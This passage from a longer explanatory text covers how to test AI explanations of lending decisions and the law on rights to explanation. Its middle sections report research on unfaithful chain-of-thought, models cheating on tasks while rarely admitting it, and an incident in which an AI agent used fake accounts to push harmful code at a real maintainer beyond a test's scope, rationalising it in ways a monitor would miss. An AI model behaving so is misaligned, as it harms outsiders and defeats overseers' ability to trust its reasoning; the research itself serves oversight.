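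Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) later developed a defence that looks for models that treat artificial copies differently from similar real cases. The same year, Laberge and colleagues found an attack that works without changing the model. By choosing SHAP's reference cases selectively, they cut the apparent importance of a sensitive feature by up to 90% without setting off the checks for a biased sample. These are laboratory demonstrations, but a lender accused of discrimination would have a motive to try something similar. An auditor should choose the reference cases and run the explanation software instead of accepting a finished report.

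### Planting a known fault

A tester who plants a fault in a model knows what a good explanation should reveal. For example, the lender could train a copy of its model on altered records in which everyone from one postcode defaulted. If the explanation method then explains that postcode's refusals mainly by income, the lender shouldn't trust it.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues ran tests of this kind on image classifiers in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020). They trained a network to tell birds from dogs using pictures that always showed birds against sky and dogs against a bamboo forest. The attribution methods passed this test by highlighting the backgrounds, but they did much worse at revealing wrong labels in the training pictures. Some methods also gave almost the same explanation after the researchers replaced the weights in the network's upper layers with random numbers,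 which means they would miss serious damage to a model. The study's 54 human participants mostly judged the models by their predictions rather than the explanations.

The backgrounds were an easy case because the researchers knew what to look for. In a 2022 follow-up, Adebayo and colleagues found that explanations often didn't help people who didn't already suspect the fault, especially when the fault was hard to see, such as a slight blur. Sometimes the explanations pointed to a fault in a model that had none. The postcode test would therefore show that a method can find a bad postcode rule, but it would give little evidence that the method can find faults nobody has thought to plant.

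### Asking a language model for its reasons

Researchers test a language model's explanation of its answer by asking the same question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer when the hint is present, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should mention it.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues tested whether GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 would mention a bias that the researchers had added to the prompt. In one version, the prompt included worked examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often and wrote reasoning to support it. Across 13 kinds of task, such biases lowered accuracy by as much as 36%. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, and only one mentioned the bias.

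Those models lacked the long training in step-by-step reasoning that later models received. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested two of these later models with six kinds of hint, including a remark that a professor favoured one answer and a note that claimed to give the answer, obtained through unauthorised access. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both acknowledged hints less often on harder questions. Claude's unfaithful reasoning was longer on average than its faithful reasoning, so the omissions weren't due to brevity.

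In a further experiment, Anthropic trained models on tasks with a built-in way to cheat. The models learned to cheat in over 99% of cases, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

A lender could copy the hint test with little effort. It could add a note to some files saying that the branch manager expects a refusal, see whether the agent refuses more people, and count how many letters mention the manager.

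A model's account can be unfaithful even when the model has no reason to conceal how it reached an answer. In the March 2025 work that traced the Dallas question, Anthropic also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the rough size of the total while another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. That method is valid, but the traced computation was different. The model had presumably learned to explain addition from people's explanations, which is a separate skill from doing addition.

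### What written reasoning can reveal

Text that a model writes before its answer is better evidence than a reason it gives afterwards. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that developers train reasoning models mainly by rewarding the final answer. Because they don't directly supervise the reasoning, it may contain things that training would penalise in the answer, such as an intention to misbehave. An automated monitor that reads the reasoning may then catch what the answer leaves out.

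How well this works depends partly on what the monitor is looking for. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes influence (why a model gave an answer) from process (which steps it took). Whether the missed payment led to the refusal is a question about influence, which the hint tests also measure. A model can easily use a single hint without writing anything down. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, the outside evaluator, made the hints complicated enough that using them took real working, and the models' reasoning then nearly always showed that they had used them. Refusing an applicant over one missed payment takes hardly any working, so the model's reasoning may not show that the payment was the cause.

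Newer tests score how well a monitor can judge a model by reading its reasoning. In *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), Guan and colleagues at OpenAI found that most leading models were fairly but not perfectly monitorable, and that longer reasoning generally helped. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) used six of their tests on 12 models. One of the tests plants answer hints in hard science questions, and a monitor that can't see the final answer has to predict from the reasoning whether the hint influenced that answer. The researchers also measured how well each model followed instructions about what its reasoning should look like. The relationship between this control and how hard a model was to monitor varied with the instruction and the test.

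Visible reasoning may provide less evidence for testing explanations in the future. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in November 2026 that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. If so, the ability will probably grow as models improve, even if no developer wants it to.

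AISI also reported that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, had looked at four alternatives: a model's behaviour, its internal activations and circuits, its memory, and training for honesty. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers use an indicator to track each of five conditions that monitoring depends on, so that outsiders can see where monitoring first breaks down.

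### Replaying a decision with one fact changed

An investigator can test a model's explanation by experiment. If the missed payment caused the refusal, removing it from the stored file and running the agent again should change the recommendation. Chance affects each run, so the investigator needs many runs of both versions. If the agent refuses in 92 of 100 runs with the missed payment and in 15 of 100 without it, the missed payment strongly affected the recommendation, even if the letter gives another reason.

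The change should also be one that would disprove a wrong explanation. *Sample binary causal claims*, a web page of such tests, describes a model that answered questions about a field called relatedReviews in a program. In 22 of 30 answers, the model wrote related_reviews instead. The proposed explanation was that the model converts names made of recognisable words into a more usual spelling. When the field was renamed xyzFooBar, the model wrote related_reviews in none of 30 answers. The page counts this as support, but under almost any explanation, the model would stop writing a name that no longer appeared in the question. Renaming the field bookPrices would have been a harder test.

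### The July 2026 incident

AISI ran a much larger set of replays after one of its own tests went wrong. In July 2026, it was measuring how well AI agents could break into simulated computer networks. It had deliberately left internet access on and switched off some safeguards. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times and found 19 out-of-scope actions on the real internet, spread over ten runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model's unsanctioned actions occurred in nine of its 43 runs.

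In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test, and used fake accounts to press for its approval. Nobody approved the code, and AISI found no real harm.

In its reasoning, the model described the people it was targeting as characters in the exercise, which could explain the attack. Axios reported in *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) that, in August, AISI couldn't yet tell how far the agent had believed its situation was fictional. If a mistaken belief had caused the attack, correcting that belief should have stopped it, and AISI could test that.

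Agents on long tasks regularly condense their work into a summary and continue from there. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, took the summary from just before the model submitted its code. They replaced misleading words, such as "personas" for the people involved, and added up to 16 clarifications. Some indicated that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise or that the attack would affect real people. Others removed details that the model had treated as signs of a simulation. The team tried nine versions, from no clarifications to all 16, and ran each 25 times per model. A simulator without internet access generated the responses to the agent's actions. Separately, the researchers asked the model whether attacking would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the test.

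After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope, but even with all 16 in place, it still went on with the attack in every run. When the researchers added a section explicitly prohibiting the attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs. Because the sample is small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

So an order not to attack had a large effect, while 16 clarifications about who the target was had no effect that the researchers could see. This is fairly strong evidence that the stated reason, that the target wasn't real, didn't drive the attack. It isn't conclusive, because the model might judge whether the target is real differently when asked than in the middle of a task. Järviniemi and colleagues also changed several facts at once, choosing clarifications at random for the in-between versions,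 so we can't tell from the main results what each one contributed. They also put the order in the agent's own summary, whereas a real user would normally put it in the instructions.

The gap between answers and behaviour wasn't unique to Mythos 5. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. But the result depended on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models, all made by Anthropic. Anyone who tests a lending agent by asking it questions should expect its answers to depend on the wording too, and should try several versions of each question.

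### The reasons Mythos 5 gave

When researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often argued that it was in a simulation, for reasons that didn't support that conclusion. They listed 15 kinds of invalid justification. The most common, at 90%, was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers also have in their projects. In 34% of cases, Mythos 5 argued that the exercise had to be solvable, which assumes that attacking the maintainer was the intended solution. In 12%, it cited dates in 2026 as a sign of an artificial world, though the model came out in June 2026.

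Every invalid justification the team found favoured a simulation, whereas random mistakes would have gone both ways. In the 25 runs with all 16 clarifications, the longer Mythos 5 kept attacking, the more often it answered that the maintainer was simulated. But another model reviewed what the agent had seen during those runs and judged that in 18 of them the new evidence pointed against any link between the maintainer and the exercise. It found evidence for a link in only one.

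Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", meaning reasoning that reaches whatever conclusion lets the task continue. This makes monitors less reliable, because a monitor that reads the reasoning finds a calm explanation of why everything is fine. Anthropic had concluded that its own monitor would probably have missed a similar Mythos 5 incident for this reason.

The reasoning was still useful for comparing models that behaved alike. In a second study, the team put eight models through 100 simulated security exercises and counted how often each one tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other six in 8% or fewer. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 never did, but their reasoning differed. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, while GPT-5.5 mostly mentioned practical obstacles. That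 suggests GPT-5.5 might attack if it were easier, although this inference again depends on the reasoning being faithful.

### What the replays left unexplained

Nobody has established why Mythos 5's answers differed from its behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded finished tasks, and so favoured models that use their reasoning to find a way to continue. They describe their evidence as indirect because they lack information about how Anthropic trained the model. Their main sources are also the reasoning and answers of the model they are investigating.

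It is also unclear why newer models did better. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks improved training may have helped, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognised a test. In the second study, the possibility of an alignment test (a check on whether a model behaves as intended) appeared in Mythos 5's reasoning in only 2% of runs, but much more often in the reasoning of the newer Anthropic models. A lender would have the same trouble interpreting a good test result if its agent could tell test files from real ones.

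A replay is itself a simulation, so a model that writes "these people aren't real" during one is correct. Only 9% of Mythos 5's replays show it considering whether its tool results were simulated, so such doubts probably don't explain its behaviour. GPT-6 Astra suspected a simulation so often that the researchers left it out of the main replay results. They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model describes its surroundings as simulated, since models sometimes do this in real use. OpenAI found such statements in 0.76% of its internal traffic.

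AISI could do all this because it had the full reasoning of every model, which few deployers get. As of May 2026, according to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI showed its customers only summaries of its models' reasoning. Anthropic showed the full reasoning, a summary or nothing, depending on the model and settings, and by default it showed no reasoning for its Mythos and Fable models.

Summaries of a model's reasoning can also mislead. When AISI's team ran the replays with summarised reasoning, between 15% and 45% of the transcripts, depending on the model, contained a refusal to continue. The team thinks these refusals came from the separate model that writes the summaries. A lender that stored only such summaries could have a record of a refusal that its agent never made.

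## What the law requires people to be told

A lender may have a faithful explanation for refusing an applicant but prefer not to share it. Whether the law allows this depends on where the applicant lives, what kind of decision the lender made and how much of it was automated. The lender has to work out whether it has a duty to explain, what the explanation must contain, what it may withhold and how quickly it must answer.

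### Does a duty apply?

In the EU, the main law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people a right not to face decisions that rest "solely" on automated processing, if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, another law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision.

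Article 15(1)(h) also gives people subject to such a decision the right to ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and likely consequences of the processing. Articles 13 and 14 require companies to provide the same information without being asked.

On 7 December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held in case C-634/21 that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract. The case concerned a loan applicant whom a bank had refused after receiving a score from SCHUFA, a credit bureau. Before the ruling, bureaus and banks could use the word "solely" to avoid explaining a refusal. The bureau could argue that it only calculated the score and that the bank made the decision, while the bank could reply that it didn't know how the bureau had calculated the score.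 Under the ruling, a bureau whose score is used this way owes the explanation, which makes sense because it knows the method.

The lender with the published formula does its own scoring, so the bureau only supplies it with facts. If the lender's software sends out refusals without human involvement, Article 22 applies to the lender. If a loan officer signs off on the refusals, whether Article 22 applies depends on what the officer does. EU data protection authorities advise that a token check doesn't count as human involvement, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result. A record containing only "one loan officer; no change" would be weak evidence that the review met this standard.

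The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over software that automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer reviews, and permanently closed their accounts if the low reviews persisted. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, dated 8 October 2026, gives two grounds for the fine: Uber made fully automated decisions that the GDPR prohibits, and it didn't tell drivers enough about them. Better explanations would have addressed only the second ground, because explaining a prohibited decision doesn't make it lawful. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber has stopped the violations but has appealed, so the fine isn't final.

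### The harm condition in Germany

On 21 October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided four cases about how much SCHUFA has to explain. The cases concern letters from 2023, so they deal with the old score rather than the points table that SCHUFA introduced in March 2026. Blasek (2025) counts more than 250 criteria behind the old scores for different industries.

*Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes one case in which SCHUFA sent a man a letter with a table of all the scores it had given its customers about him over the previous twelve months, and a rating for each type of data. The estimated probability that he would meet his obligations ranged from 2.13% to 22.43% in response to inquiries from the same bank, and the letter didn't explain why. A court in Chemnitz rejected his claim for an explanation of the calculation. On appeal, a court in Dresden ordered SCHUFA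 to disclose the weights of the criteria that affected his score most. The Dresden court considered it irrelevant whether the score had harmed him.

The Federal Court disagreed and sent all four cases back to Dresden. It held that a score significantly affects someone only if a third party relies mainly on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. SCHUFA therefore doesn't have to explain the calculation to someone who is just curious. It also may not have to explain its "base score", which it says it calculates only for the person's own information and never sends to companies.

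The court made it easier for claimants to prove harm. A refused customer can't see how a bank reached its decision, so a claimant has to prove only that SCHUFA sent the company a score and that the company made an unfavourable decision at around the same time. The court then presumes that the score was the main cause unless SCHUFA shows otherwise. SCHUFA can't do so merely by pointing out that banks have a legal duty to assess creditworthiness themselves, because this doesn't show how much weight a bank gave the score. Six higher regional courts had demanded more from claimants, according to *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026).

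Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, welcomes this "lightning and thunder rule" but calls the harm condition a disastrous choice. Hubrig argues that people should be able to examine a scoring system before it excludes them, and that the condition makes the right of access merely a tool for limiting damage.

The objection is reasonable, but it is weaker for factual errors. Another part of Article 15 lets people ask a company for a copy of the data it holds about them, and for any available information about where the data came from, whether or not anyone has made an automated decision. The applicant could have found the stranger's missed payment in the bureau's file before she applied for the loan. But she can't demand to be told in advance how much a missed payment lowers a bureau's score.

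### Credit, high-risk AI and the United States

The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, sets a lower threshold. Under Article 18(8), a lender must give consumers an explanation on request whenever the creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if a loan officer signs off on the decision. Górski considers this much clearer than the GDPR because it avoids disputes over who really made the decision.

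Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that people make with the help of software. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system, such as one that ranks job applicants. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. But Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide a right to an explanation. Górski concludes that it doesn't apply to credit scoring, because the Consumer Credit Directive already provides that right. Article 86 could be more useful to a job applicant rejected by a recruiter who had read a software ranking, since the GDPR's right may not cover a decision that a person really made.

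The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the country's version of Article 22. It allows most solely automated decisions, provided the organisation tells people about them and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

The United States has no general federal right to an explanation, but its rule for credit is older and in some ways stricter than the EU's. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing regulation, Regulation B, a creditor that refuses an application must give the applicant reasons, whether software or a person made the decision.

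Colorado's SB 26-189 covers more than credit decisions. From 1 January 2027, it applies to automated technology that materially influences important decisions in areas such as lending, employment and housing. Companies must tell people that they use the technology, and give them more information after an unfavourable result. The law, passed in 2026, replaced a broader AI law from 2024 that had not yet taken effect.

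### What must the explanation contain?

The leading ruling on this point is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy enough.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that it didn't have to disclose anything more because of a trade secret. It had already told CK that it gave certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019, the court found that this explanation didn't let her understand how the company had arrived at her score. That decision became final, but the company provided nothing further. When CK asked the City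 of Vienna to enforce the decision, the city refused, saying the company had already done enough.

CK sued again, and the Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what Dun & Bradstreet owed her. The expert's list was demanding:

- the personal data that went into each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value she received for each factor
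- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted a list of the scores that the company had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check whether the company's explanation was true. She had good reason to check, because the information the company had given her showed very good credit standing, yet the operator had refused her for poor credit.

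The Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand. A complex formula, such as an algorithm, does not meet that standard, and neither does a detailed description of every step. The company must explain its system even if the system is complex.

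The Court reasoned from the purpose of the right, which is to let people express their point of view and contest the decision. They can't do so effectively if they don't understand the reasons for it. A formula with hundreds of terms might be accurate and still be useless to CK. But if the lender sent the applicant its four-term formula with her own values filled in and a sentence on each term, she would probably have all the Court requires.

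The words "actually applied" require the explanation to be faithful as well as clear. A company risks breaking the law if it sends an explanation generated by a separate method without checking that it matches the model. The Court also held that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain the procedure behind the real assessment if its result differed from the one CK had been given. But the Court didn't adopt the expert's list, so CK had no general right to the material she would need to check the explanation herself.

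The Court of Justice of the European Union suggested that the Vienna court could accept an explanation of how far a change in the personal data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. This helps, but a lender shouldn't rely on it alone, because an explanation based on the smallest change needed may mention the applicant's income and omit her missed payment. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court's press release on the ruling, states the aim more fully, saying that people should understand which of their data the company used and how.

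Germany's Federal Court applied this standard to SCHUFA's 2023 letters and found them inadequate for any score that counts as an automated decision. The letters listed types of data, such as past payment problems and length of credit history, and rated each on a scale from "++" to "--". The court held that SCHUFA must explain the criteria behind those ratings and how it weighs the types of data against each other. SCHUFA must also address obvious questions, such as why one person's scores differ so widely.

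The court ruled that SCHUFA doesn't have to describe each step of the calculation, and that the GDPR doesn't require it to explain how scientifically sound its scores are. The court also found two phrases in the Dresden order too vague: the criteria that affect the score "most strongly", and the score's "informative value". The claimants may now reword their requests.

Both phrases also appeared in a government bill on scoring, which Blasek summarises. The bill lapsed before parliament passed it. A new provision on scoring, section 37a of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, took effect on 20 November 2026. If it uses similar wording, courts may still have to decide what the phrases mean.

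### Reasons for a credit refusal

Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive requires a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing, its significance, and its effects on the decision. Górski points out that the required content is still vague, since the "logic" could be anything from a note that the lender used AI to a set of formulas. The wording resembles the GDPR's, so courts will probably look to *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* for guidance.

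Article 19 may be more useful to the applicant with the stray missed payment. If a lender refuses credit because of what it found in a database, it must tell the consumer the result of the search, which database it used and which categories of data it considered. She would learn that the problem was in the bureau's file, and could then ask the bureau for the entry and its source.

Article 86 of the AI Act requires less detail. The deployer has to explain the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. "Our software scored your application, and a loan officer followed its recommendation because of your credit history" might be enough. The applicant could easily read that without realising that someone else's debt was involved.

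American creditors have to give the specific principal reasons for a refusal, or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Under Regulation B, a creditor can't just say that she failed to reach the qualifying score or didn't meet its internal standards. The official commentary advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. It also requires the creditor to disclose the real reason even if the applicant may not see how it relates to creditworthiness.

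The commentary lets lenders choose how to pick the reasons from a credit score. They can lawfully pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who barely passed, or those on which she fell furthest below the average of all applicants. Suppose people who barely pass have one missed payment on average. The applicant also has one, so under the first method her letter may mention only her loans, her income and her time at her address. Now suppose that only one applicant in five has a missed payment, and nobody has more than one. The average applicant then loses 12 points for missed payments, while she loses 60. Under the second method, this 48-point difference would probably put the missed payment at the top of her letter, which would alert her to the error.

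Another American law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, makes up for some of this. A lender that refuses someone partly because of a credit report must name the bureau that supplied it and tell her that she can get a free copy and dispute its contents. Even if the letter leaves out the missed payment, she would know to check the report.

In May 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew two circulars on how these rules apply to AI, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The first, from 2022, had stated that a creditor can't excuse itself by arguing that its algorithm is too complex to explain. The second, from 2023, had warned creditors not to tick the closest reason on a sample form if it wasn't the actual, specific reason. Creditors still have to give specific and accurate reasons, because the circulars interpreted Regulation B and didn't create that duty. But the withdrawal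 suggests that federal enforcement is less likely, and applicants can no longer cite the circulars as current guidance.

### What may a company withhold?

Dun & Bradstreet had relied on an Austrian law that normally denied people access to their data if it would reveal a company's trade secret. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR rules out such a blanket exception. If a company believes that part of an explanation is a trade secret, it must give that part to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much of it, if any, the person may see.

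The same procedure applies to information about other people, such as the stranger whose missed payment is on the loan applicant's file. If the bureau refused to name the creditor to protect the stranger's privacy, an authority could look at the entry and decide how much the applicant should see. The authority could also see that the match was based on a surname and an address.

Germany's Federal Court likewise rejected SCHUFA's general claim that explaining its weighting would expose a protected algorithm. A competitor can't rebuild the model from an explanation of which types of data count most and why the person was rated poorly on one of them. The ruling doesn't entitle anyone to the algorithm itself.

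Regulation B causes fewer conflicts over secrecy because creditors must give the reasons for a decision but need not disclose how much each one counted. A lender can say that it refused an applicant because of a missed payment without revealing that a missed payment lowers a credit score by 60 points.

Spain's Supreme Court went further in September 2025, when it ordered the government to hand over the source code of BOSCO, a program that checks whether a household qualifies for a discount on its electricity bill. Civio, a Spanish transparency foundation, had asked for the code after finding that the program turned down some people who were entitled to the discount. The government refused, and lower courts agreed, citing intellectual property and the security of public computer systems. The Supreme Court held that neither ground justified a complete refusal when a public authority was using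 the program to decide on people's social rights.

This ruling need not conflict with the Court of Justice's view that an algorithm is not an explanation, because the two rulings serve different people. CK needed to understand one decision about herself and could have done little with the code. Civio wanted to check whether the government's software correctly applied the legal conditions for the discount, which a programmer can do by reading the code. Civio also relied on public-access law, which applies to government bodies, so the ruling wouldn't help it obtain a private lender's model. In the Houston teachers' case, by contrast, the American court let the software company keep its secret and made the school district responsible for changing its policy.

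### By when?

| Law | When it applies | What the person gets | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Solely automated decision with significant effects | The procedure and principles actually applied | One month after the request, with up to two more for complex or numerous requests |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Credit assessment that involves automated processing of personal data | The logic, risks, significance and effects of the processing | None fixed for the explanation; the lender must report a refusal without delay |
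| AI Act, Article 86 | Decision based on a high-risk AI system, where no other EU law gives the right | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | None fixed |
| Regulation B (US) | Any refusal of credit | The specific principal reasons | Notice within 30 days of a complete application; if it omits the reasons, 30 days after the applicant asks for them |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Automated technology materially influences an important decision | A plain-language account of the decision and the technology's role | 30 days after an unfavourable decision |

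People can wait much longer for an explanation than the legal deadlines allow. CK won a final court decision in October 2019, and more than five years later the Court of Justice was still explaining what Dun & Bradstreet had to tell her. The American approach has a practical advantage because the creditor must write to every refused applicant, whereas under Article 15 the applicant has to know that the right exists and ask.

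Article 86 also sets no deadline for answering, so an answer could arrive after the deployer has deleted its logs, which the AI Act may allow after six months.

The 2026 amendments delayed the AI Act's main rules on stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2027, which makes it less clear when Article 86 starts to apply. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those rules, so a lawyer could argue that it already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, and a person probably could not rely on it before the rules that define those systems take effect. A careful deployer would prepare explanations now and expect disputes about the date.

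Those amendments didn't change Article 22 of the GDPR. A separate European Commission proposal from November 2025 would reword the article to make clear that a company may use an automated decision for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. The proposal would also let companies refuse or charge for access requests that people make for purposes other than protecting their data. That could hurt someone who asks for an explanation to prepare a lawsuit. Unless the proposal becomes law, companies have to follow the existing text as the courts have interpreted it.

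### Is the right to an explanation a "regulatory fiction"?

Górski argues that technical explanations create a "regulatory fiction", in which companies formally comply with transparency rules but the people affected gain nothing. The methods were built for developers who want to improve their models. When a lender passes the output on to a customer, she gets a list of weights she can't interpret. In research Górski cites, even lawyers were unsure what to make of documents in which software had highlighted the passages that most influenced its classification.

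Courts had contributed to the problem by requiring too little explanation. According to Górski, an appeal court in Amsterdam and Austria's Federal Administrative Court both accepted explanations that gave the general weight of each factor across all cases. These weights can mislead people about their own cases. For example, a model may give income half the weight overall, even though one applicant was refused because of her credit history.

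Górski's remedy is for lenders to justify their decisions much as judges do, by setting out the facts of the case, the relevant legal and contractual rules, and an argument that connects them to the result. Górski thinks a description of a model's internal workings is about as useful to a consumer as a report of which neurons fired in a judge's brain.

The Court of Justice has since rejected the practices Górski describes. After *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a company can't satisfy the GDPR by sending a formula, and it has to explain both the general mechanism and the result in the individual case. The Court judges the explanation by whether it equips the person affected to contest the decision, which is very close to what Górski wants. Under the German judgments, a table of ratings that seemed compliant in 2023 is no longer enough.

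The Court's standard also avoids a weakness in Górski's, which a lender could meet with a persuasive justification that leaves out the real cause of a refusal. Such a justification wouldn't describe the procedure "actually applied", as the Court requires.

Górski's charge is therefore too strong as a description of EU law, though it fits much of the practice. CK received information that contradicted the decision, and the city responsible for enforcement accepted that information. Most people who get a clear but false explanation will have no reason to go to court, and the Court of Justice gave them no simple way to check it. The rehearings in Dresden will be an early test of how much the new standard changes, because the judges must decide what SCHUFA has to write to four people.

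## Helping a person change or challenge a decision

After a lender explains a refusal, recourse makes sense if the applicant accepts the refusal as correct, and contesting it makes sense if she thinks it is wrong. An explanation that helps with one may not help with the other.

Suppose the lender writes that she would have got the loan if she earned 800 more a month. This is true, and it could help someone who really had missed a payment, but it is useless to this applicant because it doesn't suggest that her record is false.

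Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, explain that recourse changes both the person, who becomes someone who would repay, and the decision, while contesting changes only the decision, because she would have repaid all along. Huang and Grote add that recourse depends on things a person can change, while grounds for contesting are often things she can't, such as her race or age. The lender has little reason to hide how someone could become a better customer, but it may have good reason to hide its own mistake.

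### True reasons that don't help

An explanation can be true and still not help someone who only wants to change the decision. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) tested the explanations that language models write when fixed rules turn down a request. In one test case, a family applying for public housing in the United States has more than $100,000 in net assets and owns a home it could live in. Under the federal rules, either fact is enough for a refusal. Gemma-4-12B, a small open-weight model, explained that the family's assets were over the limit and cited the right regulation. But if the family brings its assets under the limit and reapplies, it will be refused again because of the home.

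Arunkumar calls an explanation recourse-valid if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision while the request stays the same. To pass this test, the explanation must cite at least one changeable fact from each reason that would be enough for a refusal by itself, because any reason it misses will still block the request. Mathematicians call a set that includes at least one item from each group a hitting set.

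Suppose a lender stops using its score and instead refuses anyone with a missed payment and anyone with three or more open loans. An applicant refused under both rules needs to know about both. But if each rule applies only to people who have lived at their address for less than two years, a full explanation of either rule is enough, because both stop applying once she has lived there for two years.

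Arunkumar turned seven real rule systems into programs that give an exact decision in every possible case. Three cover food assistance, public housing and student aid, and the other four govern requests in computer systems. In six of the seven, for at least 95% of refusals with two or more separate reasons, no single reason was enough to show how to get the decision changed. In the seventh, the reasons shared a fact, so any one of them was enough.

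Twenty language models then explained up to 420 refusals each, under various instructions, which produced 141,750 explanations. When several reasons applied, the share of explanations that gave recourse ranged from 23% for Gemma-3-12B to 99% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. More reasons made the task harder for every group of models:

| Separate reasons for the refusal | 11 small open models | 4 open models that reason first | 5 leading commercial models |
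|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 59% | 97% | 99% |
| 3 | 33% | 92% | 98% |
| 4 or more | 12% | 76% | 84% |

The useless explanations also give true reasons, so checking whether the reasons are true doesn't identify them. Given one explanation that offered recourse and one that didn't, this check would pick the useful one 49% of the time, no better than chance. Language models acting as judges had similar trouble. When Arunkumar asked three of them whether the reasons were correct, they rated 84% to 89% of explanations 4 or 5 out of 5. When asked instead whether acting on the explanation would work, GPT-6 Luna could pick the useful one 97% of the time, but Qwen3.8-27B only 67%. A deployer would therefore have to test a judge on cases with known answers before relying on it.

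Telling the models to state exactly what the person should change made almost no difference, but telling them to name every rule behind the refusal raised the results of 14 open models by 14 to 61 percentage points. Letting a model reason before it answered also helped. Three small models did best, averaging 95%, when the program that made the decision gave them the complete list of reasons and they only had to put it into words.

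These results also raise doubts about the official American advice that giving a refused borrower more than four reasons is unlikely to help. If five separate rules each block the loan, an applicant who is told only four reasons can fix all four and still be refused. Arunkumar suggests that lenders name every reason or at least say that there are more.

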